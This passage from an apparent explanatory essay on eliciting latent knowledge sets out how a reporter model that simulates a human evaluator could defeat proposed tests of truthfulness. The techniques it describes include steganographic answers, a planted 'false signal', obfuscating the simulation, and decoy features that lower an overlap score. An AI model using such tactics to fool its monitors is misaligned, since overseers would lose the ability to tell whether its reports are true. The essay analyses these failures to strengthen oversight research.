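To avoid choosing one set of activations, developers could train many reporters, each with a different random subset of the predictor's activations, and hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. The Alignment Research Center objects that this fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose a truthful reporter needs 10,000 activations, a simulator needs 3 others, and each subset keeps any given activation with probability 0.9999. About 37 per cent of subsets then allow translation, but only about 1 in 9,000 allows translation and rules out simulation, so 1,000 reporters would probably include none with such a subset. Dropping activations in cleverer patterns might improve the odds, but the same kind of counterexample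 applies.

Instead of selecting activations, developers could compress them. A third network would turn the predictor's state into a short code that is enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. But the compressor could simulate the evaluator, working out what the evaluator would believe about every question and encoding only those beliefs. This code can be shorter than a truthful one because it leaves out everything that is meaningless to the evaluator.

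The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether any network could do this efficiently, since the simplest method involves listing every possible world. It expects the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. An experimenter would then have to patch the predictor's features as well as the code, because the simulation would have happened before the reporter read anything.

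### Rewarding answers that depend on hidden facts

Developers could also reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state even when the footage stays the same. Some entrants suggested this because a theft that leaves the footage unchanged affects only a truthful reporter's answer.

A simulator can earn the reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If the evaluator would be 90 per cent sure that the diamond is safe, the simulator can use unrelated activations to pick the one case in ten where it says "gone". Its answers then depend on hidden features without reporting what those features represent. The simulator would also mislead an overlap test if it used different activations for each question, because they would enter different dependence sets and lower its overlap.

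Random answers are not very useful, so many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter only if another network could use its answers, usually to guess the predictor's activations. The reporter can respond with *steganography*, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one. It might encode the activations in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions where the evaluator has no idea what is true. Developers could limit the answers to "yes" and "no" and check that they are consistent, but the reporter could still encode information in answers about some facts, such as events on the far side of the moon. Whenever tampering is possible, the evaluator can't rule out many different accounts of what happened in the vault, so the reporter can encode its message in its choice of account.

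Another entry penalized answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state changes only slightly. A simulator's answer does this once the screen rises too fast for the camera. But it is hard to decide what counts as a slight change. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes, so a truthful answer should flip.

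### Interventions and the false signal

One prizewinning entry turned a procedure similar to patching into a training method, with the reporter itself defining the change:

1. Choose a hypothetical answer, such as "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?"
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
3. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
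4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether the answers fit the hypothetical.

If the reporter is truthful, the change should alter the diamond's location, and the consequences should follow from the predictor's own model of the world. A simulator has no direct access to the diamond's location, so its answers should be less consistent with one another.

The method works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, a condition that again fails when facts have no fixed place. Even if the developers get around this, a simulator can pass by checking one part of the predictor, which the Alignment Research Center calls the "signal". As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the evaluator. If something has changed the signal, the reporter treats the new value as a code for a hypothetical situation. For example, 7 might stand for "someone has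 stolen the diamond", and the reporter would then simulate a person who looks at the footage and answers on that assumption.

Changing one number is a much smaller intervention than rewriting the robber's movements, so the search in the second step will return that change. All later answers then fit the hypothetical, although they come from the simulated person rather than the predictor's model of the vault.

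This reporter reads the same signal for every question, which is the kind of sharing the overlap test is meant to detect. But the signal has its normal value on every ordinary input, so patching between ordinary inputs would leave it unchanged. The experimenter would have to try unusual values, and even that would be harder if the simulator spread the signal across many features or used a separate signal for each question.

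### Hiding the simulation

Developers could also look for a model of the evaluator inside the reporter. A simulator contains a model of human reasoning, so another network might be able to use the simulator's activations to predict what people will do. Alternatively, developers could measure how little they would have to change a reporter to make it predict human behavior well.

The counterexample is a simulator that has been deliberately scrambled. Cryptographers study *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The Alignment Research Center notes that many people think this is possible, and that a simulator scrambled this way would be almost impossible to adapt to another purpose. Simpler scrambling would defeat the contest entries. If simulation is much easier than translation, even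 a scrambled simulator could be simpler and faster than a truthful reporter.

Two entries proposed repairing the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors by also penalizing any reporter that someone could easily convert into such a reporter. The same trick defeats this repair. A simulator that has memorized its predictor is easy to convert if the developers can find and delete the check for that predictor, but not if the check is scrambled together with the rest of the simulator.

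Scrambling is less effective against a test that patches the predictor. If two reporters compute the same function of the predictor's activations, changing any activation has the same effect on both reporters' outputs, however differently they work inside. So a simulator can change its dependence sets only by responding differently to altered activations, as the memorizing simulator does. This protection disappears in a language model with no clear boundary between predictor and reporter, because the experimenter may be patching the scrambled part.

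### Training on overlap itself

None of these proposals penalizes overlap directly. To do so, developers could estimate the dependence sets for pairs of questions during training and use their average overlap as the penalty. The proposals' counterexamples suggest how a simulator could respond to this penalty.

The simulator could read only the observation relevant to each question. In the earlier worked example, this lowers its overlap from 1.00 to 0.67, which is still above the 0.50 of the truthful reporter that uses separate facts. It could lower the overlap further by adding *decoys*, which are features that affect its answers only when somebody tampers with them.

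Suppose two features vary from input to input but always match each other. For the diamond question, the simulator checks that they match, and reverses its answer if they don't. This never happens in a normal run, so the check doesn't affect the error in training. But patching either feature alone breaks the match and changes the answer, which puts both in the dependence set. The original simulator used seven features for every question. With two such pairs for each question, and different pairs for different questions, its overlap becomes

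7 / (7 + 2 × 4) = 0.47,

which is lower than the truthful reporter's 0.50. The simulator still uses all the same evidence and would still be wrong about an undetectable theft.

An experimenter could expose these decoys by patching both members of a pair together, because the two would still match and the answer would stay the same. The experimenter could also check which way the answer changes. Patching in features from a case where the diamond is gone should move a truthful answer toward "no", while features from another case where it is safe should leave the answer at "yes". A decoy would reverse the answer in both cases. Developers could add these checks to the penalty, but training would then favor any simulator that passed them, such as one that decoded the change as it would a false signal.

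### Keeping the test out of training

These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail to select the truthful reporter. They don't show how often training would find the simulators they describe, and the theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't show how often training produces a simulator either. A measurement that played no part in training may still be informative, because there is no particular reason to expect a simulator to acquire decoys or a false signal unless they lower its loss.

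Experiments have found that internal detectors can become less reliable when developers train models against them. The essay *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses Bayes' rule to work out when training on a test is nevertheless worthwhile. Applied to reporters, the rule is

odds of truthful after passing = (pass rate of truthful reporters / pass rate of simulators) × odds of truthful before the test.

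Suppose one training run in ten produces a truthful reporter, and that 80 per cent of truthful reporters pass an overlap test but only 20 per cent of simulators do. Passing raises the odds that a reporter is truthful from 1:9 to 4:9, a 31 per cent chance. Developers who discard every failure would need about four runs on average to get a pass.

If the developers instead train on the test until everything passes, passing is no longer evidence of truthfulness. The chance that a reporter is truthful stays at 10 per cent unless the training itself produces more truthful reporters. If it raised their share to 40 per cent, training on the test would be better than holding it back. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* therefore rejects any general rule for or against training on such tests. But the developers could not tell from the test that the share had risen, because simulators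 would pass too.

The calculation also depends on truthful reporters passing more often than simulators. In the earlier worked example, a truthful reporter that used a shared world state had a higher overlap than a selective simulator. If most truthful reporters were like that, discarding reporters with a high overlap would increase the proportion of simulators among those left. Repeated runs may also fail for the same reason, since they use similar methods and data. Each failure should therefore lower the developers' estimate of how often their method works.

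A reporter's overlap score may be misleading even if overlap is left out of the loss. A penalty on running time or on the number of variables read can favor selective simulators, which also have low overlap. An experimenter needs to know which penalties a reporter was trained with before interpreting its score.

Christiano and colleagues still recommend using their penalties in practice. If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and reject a plan if *any* reporter warned of tampering, so one truthful reporter would be enough to catch a theft. This works only if training doesn't reward reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with one another. If it did, a warning would no longer be good evidence of tampering.

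The Alignment Research Center later looked for a method that would not depend on successfully training a truthful reporter. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers using only the fact that tampering produces good-looking footage by an unusual mechanism, which is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection.
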